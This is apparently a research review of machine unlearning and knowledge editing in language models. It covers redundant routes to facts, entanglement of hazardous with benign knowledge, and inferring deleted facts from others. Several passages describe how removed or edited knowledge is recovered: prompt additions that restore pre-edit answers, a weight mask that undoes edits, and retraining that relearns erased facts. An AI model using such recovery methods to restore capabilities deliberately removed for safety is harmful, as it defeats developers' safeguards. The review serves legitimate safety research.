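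A toy example shows how the three differ. Suppose a model reveals a password whenever an internal score reaches 6. In one version, twelve parameters each add 0.5 to the score. The password is spread over all twelve, but there is only one route to it, because deleting any one of them brings the score below 6. In another version, one parameter adds 6, and a backup parameter adds 6 only when the main one is missing. This network has two routes and almost no spread, and deleting either parameter alone leaves the score at 6. Either network could have learned the password from one sentence or from fifty different ones.

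A developer could count wordings in the data before training. Finding the routes or measuring the spread would take experiments on a trained model.

### Wordings and passages

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, deliberately varied the wording of facts and found that those learned in many wordings were easier to remove. This is surprising, since it seems natural to expect that unlearning one wording might leave the others. The biographies in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment fit that expectation, because the facts that came in more wordings survived better, but those facts were also more frequent.

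The researchers used two datasets of facts about invented people. Eval-DU+ has 862 facts about 100 people, such as who is whose father, and TOFU+ extends the TOFU questions. They fine-tuned models on the same facts in three forms: one sentence per fact, three paraphrases per fact, or three versions of a passage that mixes all the facts about one person. They then tried to remove facts using gradient ascent or a method called task vectors, which trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. They ran each method on the exact training text, on one new wording and on several new wordings.

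To compare the results, Wu and colleagues gradually strengthened the unlearning and tracked the probability the model gave to the right answers when tested with wordings it had never seen. They plotted this probability for the facts to keep against the probability for the facts to forget, each as a share of its starting value, and took the area under the curve. An area of 1 would mean perfectly selective removal, while 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate. The table averages their scores over the six combinations of method and unlearning text.

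| Model and data | One sentence per fact | Three paraphrases per fact | Mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Llama3-8B, Eval-DU+ | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Wu and colleagues report that paraphrasing did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, but this count overstates the benefit. Half use a second area measure that does not correct for how much the model knew at the start, and the paraphrased models started out knowing more. All four exceptions are on the corrected measure, where Llama3-8B did better with paraphrases in only three of six settings.

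Still, paraphrasing did not make removal harder, and there is a possible reason in the models' scores before unlearning. Llama2-7B, trained on one sentence per fact, gave the right answer an average probability of 0.95 in the sentence it had seen but only 0.47 in a new wording. With three paraphrases, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68. A model trained on one sentence seems to learn partly the sentence and partly the fact, while a model trained on several probably learns one association that serves all of them, so unlearning the fact in any wording affects the rest. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with the frequency results, because repetition in those biographies could have made removal harder and hidden a benefit from varied wording.

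The mixed passages had a larger effect. On Eval-DU+, most scores were close to 0.5, so the models lost the facts they were supposed to keep about as fast as those they were supposed to forget. The models had not learned these facts any better than the single-sentence ones, so better learning does not explain the difference. The problem mostly disappeared on TOFU+, where each passage describes an author whom the models should either forget or remember completely.

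Wu and colleagues then tested two changes to Eval-DU+. When they chose all the facts about 12 people as the targets for removal, rather than 100 scattered facts, selectivity rose in all 18 settings, by 0.02 to 0.13. When they kept the scattered facts but built each passage from separate sentences, one per fact, selectivity rose by 0.09 to 0.14. Facts are therefore harder to remove individually when they share a passage, and harder still when they share sentences. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers rewrite training data to keep likely targets apart from everything else. Developers who can identify the targets before training could also leave them out, but some removal requests arrive only after training.

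All of this evidence concerns facts that models learned by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts may be unusually easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly reports that models that handle both images and text forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. Wu and colleagues also measured only survival and collateral damage, not how easily the facts could be recovered. Whether the passage effect holds in pretraining matters because a developer could estimate from the data alone how often a dangerous fact shares a paragraph with harmless ones.

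### Backup routes

Each layer of a language model adds to the hidden representation. In most layers, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's representation separately. When an experimenter disables one layer, later layers often partly compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a model with seven billion weights, using 1,209 prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer's attention or MLP at a time, replacing its output with the output from a different prompt, and measured how much each later layer added to the score of the intact model's top answer. In one example, disabling the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. In the middle of the network, such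 responses restored about 70% of the lost score. Switching off a layer that adds 10 points to an answer's score may therefore lower that score by only about 3.

Some of the 70% comes from late MLPs rather than from second copies of the fact. Late MLPs normally push down the score of the leading answer, and they push less when that answer is weaker. By layer 23 of 32, this effect accounted for almost all of the compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they examined, neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output even when nobody has disabled anything. Self-repair therefore shows how well a network withstands damage, but it can't be used to count the routes to a fact.

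Redundant storage makes the success of knowledge editing puzzling. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT replace a fact by changing the MLP weights in one layer or a few neighbouring ones. After an edit, the model might complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". If the network has other ways to retrieve "radium", changing so few layers should not be enough to replace the answer.

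Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that the edits suppress the other routes without erasing the information they carry. They looked for a single set of weight positions in the edited layer that would undo many edits when set to zero. They trained this set, called a mask, on thousands of edits and tested it on edits to other facts, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Without the mask, the models ranked the original answer above the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. With the mask, which set 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights to zero, they did so in 82% to 90% of the training cases and 68% to 82% of the test cases. The model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of the test cases.

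In the two models they examined more closely, the edit makes the changed layer write an unusually strong signal, about 35 times the normal strength in GPT-2 XL. Attention in later layers draws so heavily on this signal that the model no longer gives the original answer, although the later MLPs work much as before. The mask removes the excess attention. When Holmov and colleagues applied it during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME depends heavily on these weights.

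If one mask can undo edits to thousands of unrelated facts, then how easily a fact returns after a ROME edit depends mostly on ROME, not on the fact. The mask also resolves the puzzle, but the answer is discouraging, because a method can pass the usual tests on a fact the model can retrieve by many routes without disabling any of them.

An attacker may not need access to the weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) recovered edited models' original answers by adding text to the prompt. For example, a model edited to name a new US president names Joe Biden again if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president. When the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, Llama3-8B gave that answer in 70% of cases after editing with one method and 73% with another. The researchers had selected cases in which edited models reverted,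 and their prompts point to the old answer, so these rates are not typical of all edits. They traced the reversions to particular attention components in later layers and found a consistent pattern in models that had undergone unlearning instead of editing.

Erased facts may also partly return by accident when other facts are removed. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, used a method that calculates which part of the weights responds to a concept and subtracts most of it. He removed three facts in turn from three small models (0.5 to 1.1 billion weights): that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the Colosseum is in Rome, and that the pancreas makes insulin. In the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, the average probability per token of the right answer about the Eiffel Tower fell from about 95% to 1 in 7,400 after the first removal, then rose to 1 in 130 after the other two. In Qwen3-0.6B,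 it fell to 1 in 540,000 and then rose to 1 in 20,000. The third model gave the right answer a low probability even before the first removal, and this changed little.

These are large relative increases, but they are weak evidence that the fact came back. The Qwen models have a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so picking one at random would give the right answer more often than 1 time in 540,000. The first removal had pushed the right answer below chance in that model, so almost any later disturbance might raise it. A model might reach even 1 in 130 by guessing among large cities. Comparing the probability of Paris with those of other cities would help show whether the fact returned. The study also covers only six facts, with no repeated runs, and Schessl's preregistered predictions did not include the return of the erased fact.

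He had also predicted that the order of removals would matter, and the evidence for that is clearer. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probability of the right answer about the Colosseum was about 43% after removing the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in one order, and 0.15% after removing them in the opposite order, although neither removal targeted the Colosseum. A forecast for one removal may therefore not hold if the same removal comes later in a series. A developer would also need to retest earlier removals after each new one.

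### Locating a fact in the weights

Many researchers have hoped to avoid these problems by finding where a model stores a fact and changing only that part, which would remove the fact without harming the rest of the model. This approach assumes that a fact occupies a limited part of the network, that researchers can identify that part, and that changing it removes the fact while changing some other part would not.

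There is reasonable evidence that facts occupy limited parts of a network, at least at the level of layers. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name in a prompt until the model stops giving the right answer, then restores the original hidden representations a few layers at a time and records where the answer returns. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and found that the layers where restoration worked best varied from fact to fact. But tracing does not identify individual weights. More recent methods have a similar limit. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes one that tests by intervention which modules matter. It then chooses weights within those modules by multiplying each weight by its gradient (how strongly a small change in it would affect the loss), so the causal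 evidence covers only the modules.

Hase and colleagues then found that tracing does not identify the right place to edit. ROME replaced facts almost perfectly in nearly every layer they tried, including layers far from where tracing had placed the fact. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Since ROME worked nearly everywhere, there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as making the true answer less likely instead of inserting a false one. Success varied more in these experiments, yet tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points of the variation. They conclude that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

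Tracing might be a poor way to find facts. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues put the facts in a known place in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). They trained two models, with seven and eight billion weights, on 90% of the TOFU questions. They then taught each model the remaining 10% while changing only a random tenth of its value vectors, the parts of the MLPs thought to store factual knowledge. They ran four unlearning methods either on those vectors or on an equally large random set elsewhere.

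Knowing the true location made no detectable difference. In 16 comparisons over five runs each, the two regions gave similar trade-offs between forgetting and retention, with every p-value above 0.3. Lee and colleagues also trained each region directly to reproduce the internal outputs of a model that had never seen the forget set, and training the wrong region worked about as well as training the right one. In a separate test on ordinary fine-tuned models, three published localisation methods did no better than choosing vectors at random. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports the same for image classifiers, where random sets of weights worked as well as those chosen for their importance.

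The case for localisation comes mostly from tests of whether the knowledge can be recovered. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. When a prompt names an athlete, MLPs in some layers add the athlete's sport to the hidden representation, and later components extract it. Methods such as causal tracing tend to select the extraction components because these have the most direct effect on the output. Changing them may block one way of expressing a fact that the earlier layers still supply.

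To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict an athlete's sport and selected the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They edited the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with seven to nine billion weights, changing only the selected layers. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half, as Deeb and Roger had done with other facts. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes on the early layers could still predict the original answer almost perfectly after the other edits, but were much less accurate after a lookup edit.

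The 20% is hard to interpret, because a model that had lost the facts and guessed among three sports would be right about a third of the time. It may mean that nothing useful remained, or that the false sports from the edit were still in place. The relearning result also comes from only one of several tasks. In another, the facts were too easy to relearn for a fair test, and on a broader set of facts none of the edited models relearned anything. Guo and colleagues could use probes because there were only three possible answers, which isn't true of knowledge about how to build a weapon. It also wasn't true of the broader set of facts, for which they needed a more laborious manual analysis.

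In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge in models and tested whether it could be recovered. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of a pool containing most of the model's weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the model's weights. The unlearning task was to forget the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

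Each method's score for how precisely it found the right weights is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target groups had changed more, or in a more telling way, than one from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means the method did not distinguish between them. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses almost as well as any method tested. An "oracle" that was given the right weights and changed only those scored 0.915. It used gradient difference, one of the simplest methods.

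Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the treated models to answer questions about other people and prompted them 200 times about each of 100 people they should have forgotten. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, and two methods designed to target particular parts of the network leaked many. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted leaking as well as the oracle did. One of the targeted methods leaked no phone numbers from the larger model, and nobody has explained why.

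These results suggest that the oracle's advantage comes from which weights it changes, but they don't isolate that effect because the oracle also used a different loss from the other methods. A fairer control would apply gradient difference to the wrong weights, much as Lee and colleagues did with their methods. The oracle also has an advantage that no developer has with an ordinary model, because the details to forget and those to keep were written to separate weights from the start. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories locally, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training.

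The positive and negative results can be reconciled because they mostly come from different tests. Hase and colleagues and Lee and colleagues mostly tested whether a change in the wrong place could alter the model's output, and it could. Guo and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the old knowledge would come back, and editing the right place seemed to help prevent that. An edit that overrides a fact from elsewhere in the model, as ROME does in Holmov and colleagues' account, would produce both results. If this is correct, a developer can suppress a fact without finding where it is stored but may have to find it to remove it. Repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment and then retraining the models on half of the forgotten facts would test this explanation. The image-classifier result is a reason for caution, because random weights did as well there even when the researchers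 tried to recover the forgotten class from internal representations.

No measure of spread in these experiments has been shown to predict removal difficulty. Hase and colleagues came closest when they repeated their analysis on facts that tracing had placed in only a few layers. The results were nearly identical, but the analysis tested whether tracing predicts where to edit, not whether concentrated facts are easier to remove. Lee and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues each used a single region size, so neither experiment can show whether a wider spread makes a fact harder to remove. The circuit-guided score in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) forecasts difficulty, but it is based on routes through the network rather than on the number of parameters that hold a fact.

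LACUNA hints that spread may not be the main cause. In the larger model, the email addresses that leaked with SimNPO and with the oracle belonged to largely the same people, though only a few people's addresses leaked at all. Every group had the same share of the weights, so the size of the region can't explain why these addresses were harder to remove than the rest. A direct test of the effect of spread would be to plant similar facts in 1%, 5% and 25% of a model's weights and compare how much retraining brings them back.

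## Overlap with knowledge the model must keep

The weights that hold a dangerous fact may also hold facts the developer wants to keep. Entanglement is the degree to which the two kinds of knowledge share structure. Researchers have long blamed it for the damage unlearning does to knowledge the model should keep. Dual-use knowledge can do harm or good, and many people expect hacking to be harder to remove cleanly than dangerous virology because hacking seems to share so much with ordinary programming.

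### Measuring the overlap

Entanglement differs from similarity of topic because it depends on what a particular model has learned from the texts, not just on the texts themselves. It also differs from distributed storage. A fact can be spread over a thousand weights without being entangled, if those weights do nothing else. A fact that depends on a single weight is badly entangled if a hundred harmless facts also depend on that weight.

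*Where, What, and How to Forget* gives an exact definition. The researchers paired each hazardous WMDP question with a question on the same topic that has a harmless purpose, and subtracted one hidden representation from the other. They then found the r directions along which these differences were largest. From ordinary text, they found up to 64 directions that account for most of the variation at the same point in the network. The overlap between the two groups of directions is

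Ω = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ_r) / r

where the θs are the angles between the groups, starting with the closest match. Ω is 0 if every hazardous direction is perpendicular to all the ordinary ones, and 1 if the ordinary directions fully contain the hazardous ones.

Across three models and the three WMDP subjects, Ω ranged from about 0.19 to 0.32, which the paper describes as partial separation. But random directions would overlap far less. In Qwen3-8B, where these representations typically have 4,096 numbers, 64 random directions would give an Ω of about 64/4,096, or 0.016. Ω also doesn't measure how much knowledge of hacking shares with knowledge of defensive security, because subtracting the harmless question removes whatever the two questions have in common.

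### Why overlap causes damage

A toy model with two weights shows the mechanism. It represents each question as a pair of numbers, multiplies each number by its own weight, and adds the results to get a score for the right answer. It represents a dangerous question as (1, 0) and a harmless one as (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. With weights of (10, 5), both questions score 10.

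Gradient ascent moves the weights against the dangerous question's direction, because that lowers its score fastest. Subtracting 10 × (1, 0) leaves weights of (0, 5), and the dangerous score falls to 0. The harmless score also falls by 6 points, to 0.8 × 5 = 4. That loss equals the 10 points lost on the dangerous question multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. If the directions had been perpendicular, the harmless score would not have changed.

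Training on the retain set can repair the damage, but it also restores some of the dangerous capability. Adding 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the weights gives (3.6, 9.8), which restores the harmless score to 10 and raises the dangerous score to 3.6. In this example, overlap slows the removal but doesn't prevent it. If the developer keeps alternating the two steps, each rebound is 36% of the last, and the weights approach (0, 12.5), where the dangerous score is 0 and the harmless score is 10.

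The result is worse for knowledge outside the retain set. The score for a third question, with the representation (0, 1), unintentionally rises from 5 to 12.5. Some retain sets also make removal impossible. If the developer must preserve the scores for both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), the dangerous score can't change, because it always equals the sum of those two scores divided by 1.2. Real networks are not this simple, but the example suggests that damage depends on everything the model must keep, not just on the closest piece of harmless knowledge.

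### Varying entanglement in a controlled experiment

In 2024, Maini and colleagues used the term "knowledge entanglement" for a pattern they saw in TOFU. As models forgot some fictional authors, their scores on the other fictional authors dropped sharply, and their scores on real authors dropped less. Maini and colleagues inferred the overlap from this damage, so their results cannot show that overlap causes the damage. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap before unlearning, but they compared different forget sets, which may have differed in other ways.

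In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and algorithms fixed. They trained six models with 254 million weights on the same English Wikipedia articles. The forget set was biology, about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, which the unlearning methods never trained on, and everything else went into the retain set.

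The researchers varied entanglement with selective gradient masking, a training method that reserves a small part of each layer for one subject, in this case biology. While masking is on, training on biology articles changes only the reserved weights. A random tenth of the other articles pass through the model with the reserved part switched off, and the rest train the whole model as usual. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

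To check that this had worked, they first compared the models' final-layer representations of the different subjects. On all three measures, including Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score, biology moved further from the other subjects as masking increased. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fall roughly into two groups. The retain and adjacent sets also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

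The researchers then ran three unlearning algorithms on every model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and weight divergence regularisation (WDR). WGA concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values. The table compares the ordinary model with the most disentangled ones after each had forgotten the same amount, defined as a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text.

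| Algorithm | Damage to the retain set in the ordinary model | Damage to the adjacent set in the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | Higher, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear difference |

The effect on the retain set is consistently in the same direction, but its size depends on the algorithm. WDR may show a smaller effect because it never trains on the biology text, so it does not push directly against the biology directions as gradient ascent does. RMU's fourfold difference is between very small amounts of damage, about a hundredth of WDR's. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the most disentangled models, which does not fit the trend.

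Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because altered training may have changed other properties of the models. Spread is an obvious candidate, since masking confines biology knowledge to a small part of the network. No experiment has shown that spread by itself makes removal harder, so entanglement is the likelier cause, but this design can't separate the two. The researchers also trained only one model at each level of masking, so repeating each unlearning run five times does not show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again. They measured damage at a fixed level of forgetting and did not test whether the biology knowledge would return after retraining.

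### Connections within the forget set

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025, revised 2026), Shah, Hu and Le use "entanglement" differently, to mean the links among the facts a developer wants to remove, for which "connectedness" is a clearer name. They asked whether connectedness predicts which facts leak after unlearning.

They built one network of 1,296 people, places and things from the Harry Potter books, linking those that appear in the same chapter, and another of 1,550 names from Wikipedia articles about US senators of 2000–2010. Each prompt gets a score:

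score = sum over the names in the prompt of (number of mentions × 0.85^steps)

Here "steps" is the distance in the network from that name to the nearest of a few central figures. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter and a character two steps from the nearest central figure, each once, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. Because the score is calculated from the names in the prompt, a question about the same fact scores higher if it mentions more people.

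The researchers tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 prompts on each subject and three persuasive rewordings of each prompt. They compared two unlearning methods. WHP, from the earlier study *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue text about the target in generic ways. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set.

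Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores got more factual answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlations weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33. After GA+KL, they were negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, at −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides the old associations, while gradient ascent repeatedly damages the weights that connected facts share. The toy model would behave similarly, because updates against several facts that share a direction add up along that direction.

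Connectedness therefore seems to predict leakage only weakly, and only once the algorithm is known. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in leakage.

The researchers also claim that connectedness causes the difference, because the results moved as expected when they rewrote prompts to raise or lower their connectedness scores. Raising the scores of poorly connected prompts increased the share of factual answers from 0.11 to 0.69 after WHP and reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 after GA+KL. But the rewrites changed more than connectedness. One prompt named Clinton, Obama, Biden and Kerry as sponsors of climate legislation, while its rewrite says only "several senators", which gives the model much less information. The GA+KL figures are also hard to reconcile with the negative correlation, since well-connected prompts had a higher share of factual answers than poorly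 connected ones before any rewriting (0.37 against 0.13).

The scoring could also count a response full of true but irrelevant statements as recall. The judging models are instructed to estimate what percentage of a response is factual, but their instructions include neither the question nor the right answer.

Shah and colleagues trained a predictor of factual answers on the scores, and it reached an AUC of up to 0.83. (AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) That figure overstates how well it could predict leaks, because the data include models before unlearning and the predictor's inputs show which models had undergone it. When they trained the predictor on one subject and tested it on the other, the AUC was 0.65 or 0.69, so a developer forecasting leaks for a new subject should expect something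 closer to those figures.

### Predicting damage from the text alone

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict which other knowledge an unlearning run would damage. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They tested two models, with seven and eight billion weights, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

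They measured how much perplexity rose on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on passages from other clusters. Higher perplexity means that the model finds the text harder to predict. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose by average factors of 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42, respectively. The effects weakened with distance for every method and model, but still reached other subjects. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, so on that test the drop was nearly as large for distant subjects as for neighbouring ones.

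The quantity that Su and colleagues try to predict is

ρ = log(perplexity factor on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity factor on the forget set)

A value near 0 means little collateral damage, and 1 means that performance fell as much on the evaluation set as on the forget set. The averages above correspond to roughly 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for distant subjects.

The predictor uses 80 features of the texts, such as their length, the variety of their vocabulary, and how similar the passages within a set are. The most informative features compare the two sets, and the strongest is the distance between their average sentence embeddings, which come from a small, separate model. None of the features depend on how the target model stores anything, so the comparison measures similarity of topic. Topic similarity evidently works as a partial substitute for entanglement, but it could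 not have distinguished Wybitul and colleagues' six models, which all learned from the same text.

Su and colleagues tested the predictor on subjects it had not trained on, and report rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, and at least 0.51 for NPO. Another comparison in the same paper, which they describe as using the same procedure, gives only 0.54 for gradient ascent, 0.56 for NPO and 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama-3.1-8B. They do not explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the lower figures are the safer guide. With only the distance feature and its close relatives, the correlations for the same three methods, in that order, were 0.43, 0.35 and 0.60.

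Even a perfect version of the predictor would predict only the damage, not whether the target survives. ρ is the damage divided by the forgetting achieved, so it presupposes that forgetting occurred, and rising perplexity doesn't show that knowledge has left the weights. The predictor also has to be trained on completed runs, here 90 for each combination of model and algorithm. A developer could use it to avoid testing every candidate forget set, but would still have to experiment on the model first. Removing 50 encyclopedia passages is also a much smaller task than removing a skill such as hacking.

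### Comparing hacking with dangerous biology

None of these experiments compares the overlap between hacking and programming with the overlap between dangerous virology and general biology. The belief that hacking and programming overlap more is reasonable, because an attack on a computer is often itself a program, but it rests mainly on intuition.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, come close to stating this belief. They train models to refuse hazardous questions and still answer harmless ones from the same field. For cybersecurity, but not for biology, they added harmless security documents to the training data because "benign security knowledge lies closer to the hazardous content". They give this as a reason for a design choice, not as a finding, but they did measure a large overlap in biology. When they plotted a model's representations along the two directions of greatest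 variation, 43% of ordinary virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous biology questions. Reducing each representation from 5,120 numbers to two probably makes the groups look closer than they are, and the plot has no cybersecurity questions for comparison.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* gives the belief some indirect support. The researchers unlearned each WMDP subject separately from three models, using four methods. In all 12 combinations of model and method, a larger share of the cybersecurity score survived than of the biology score, counting only accuracy above the 25% chance level. With gradient ascent on Qwen3-8B, for example, the shares were 43% and 35%. But chemistry survived about as well as cybersecurity (42% in that example), so a special connection between cybersecurity and programming probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper also reports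 the loss of general ability for each method rather than for each subject, so unlearning some subjects may have damaged general ability more than unlearning others. Its Ω scores do not settle the question, because they compare hazardous knowledge with ordinary text rather than with programming or biology in particular.

Other work shows that removing cybersecurity knowledge can damage general knowledge, but does not compare it to removing biology knowledge. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) finds the directions that represent harmless questions from dual-use fields and allows only changes perpendicular to them. Wherever WMDP cybersecurity accuracy fell substantially, general knowledge fell with it, even though the protected directions took up just 8% of the available dimensions on average in the layers he edited. In one small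 model, the cybersecurity score dropped from 38.4% to 28.1%, while the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, dropped from 52.4% to 32.3%. As with the third question in the toy model, protecting one group of harmless questions did not protect everything else.

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), redirecting a model's hidden representations while it ran cut cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and lowered its MMLU score by less than one point. Although this seems to be evidence that a capability can be removed with little damage to other knowledge, the method only suppresses the capability and leaves the weights unchanged.

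Some of the apparent overlap may also come from badly chosen data. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) classified 20 of the 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions it examined as not testing dangerous knowledge. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, report that the existing forget sets for biology and cybersecurity consist mostly of harmless text. Training a model against harmless text will damage harmless knowledge no matter how the model stores it.

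*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cleaner cybersecurity benchmark built from reports on real threats. A language model rated each report from 0 to 5 for its relevance to attacks. The researchers put reports rated 5 in the forget set and those rated below 2 in the retain set, and discarded the rest. This makes the target clearer but leaves out the mixed material, where overlap is likely to be greatest.

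Lists of tasks are even weaker evidence. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive skills with defensive ones, such as writing malware with writing security tools. The paired skills are alike, but a model could still store them separately.

Wybitul and colleagues warn that the absolute values of their entanglement measures are not comparable between pairs of fields, so computing a score for each pair would not show which is more entangled. A better test would be to remove hacking and dangerous virology separately from the same model, to the same degree, and compare the damage to programming with the damage to general biology. The tests of harmless knowledge would have to be equally demanding in both fields, and the forget sets equally free of harmless text. Retraining both treated models would show whether either capability had actually been removed.

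## Knowledge that can be rebuilt from its parts, and skills

A developer can remove a fact from a model completely and still leave the model able to infer it. A model that stores the fact that Arthur Weasley is Ron and Ginny's father can infer that they are siblings, even if it doesn't store the sibling relationship itself. Knowledge is compositional when it follows from other facts stored in the model. This differs from redundant storage, where the network has several routes to the same stored fact, and from entanglement, because the supporting facts need not share any weights with the target. Skills pose a similar but harder problem, because a skill has no list of supporting facts for a developer to go through.

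### A worked example

Suppose that nobody in a small invented world ever remarries, and that a developer wants a model to forget that Vera is Paul's mother. The model also knows four other facts:

1. Paul's father is Hugo.
2. Hugo's wife is Vera.
3. Paul's sister is Nina.
4. Nina's mother is Vera.

Facts 1 and 2 together imply the target, and so do facts 3 and 4. The developer therefore has to remove at least two further facts, one from each route. In graph theory, a set of removals that breaks every route is a cut, and the smallest such set is a minimum cut. Removing 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 would work here.

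Suppose the model also knows a fifth fact, that Nina's father is Hugo, which adds two longer routes. From facts 3, 5 and 2, the model can work out that the father of Paul's sister is married to Vera. From facts 1, 5 and 4, it can work out that Paul has the same father as Nina, whose mother is Vera. The minimum cut still contains two facts, but removing 1 and 4 or removing 2 and 3 no longer works. The developer has to remove either everything the model knows about Paul's relatives (1 and 3) or everything it knows about Vera's (2 and 4).

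If the model has also learned that Paul has a brother and that Vera is the brother's mother, the minimum cut rises to three, and each further sibling adds one. If the model had learned nothing else about the family, the minimum cut would be zero. The target is the same sentence in every case, and it could be equally frequent in the training data and stored in the same way. A difficulty score based only on the target would miss the difference.

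### Evidence that deleted facts survive through others

Researchers first tested whether models could still answer questions that depend on a removed fact. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) used NPO with training on a retain set to remove facts such as the name of Tesla's chief executive, then asked questions such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. Each question required two to four facts, of which they had usually removed one. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 66.8% on the removed facts, but only from 98.1% to 90.0% on the multi-fact questions. In the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 36.6% on the removed facts but rose from 81.4% to 88.5% on the multi-fact questions.

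The rise in Phi probably comes from the extra training, because its accuracy on longer questions about retained facts rose too. Incomplete removal doesn't explain the gap, because if only 37% of the removed facts survived, a model that needed them should not have answered 88% of the questions. Either the longer wording let the model use facts it no longer gave when asked directly, or the model had learned a shortcut, such as a direct association between Tesla and Pretoria. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not test whether anyone could derive the deleted fact itself.

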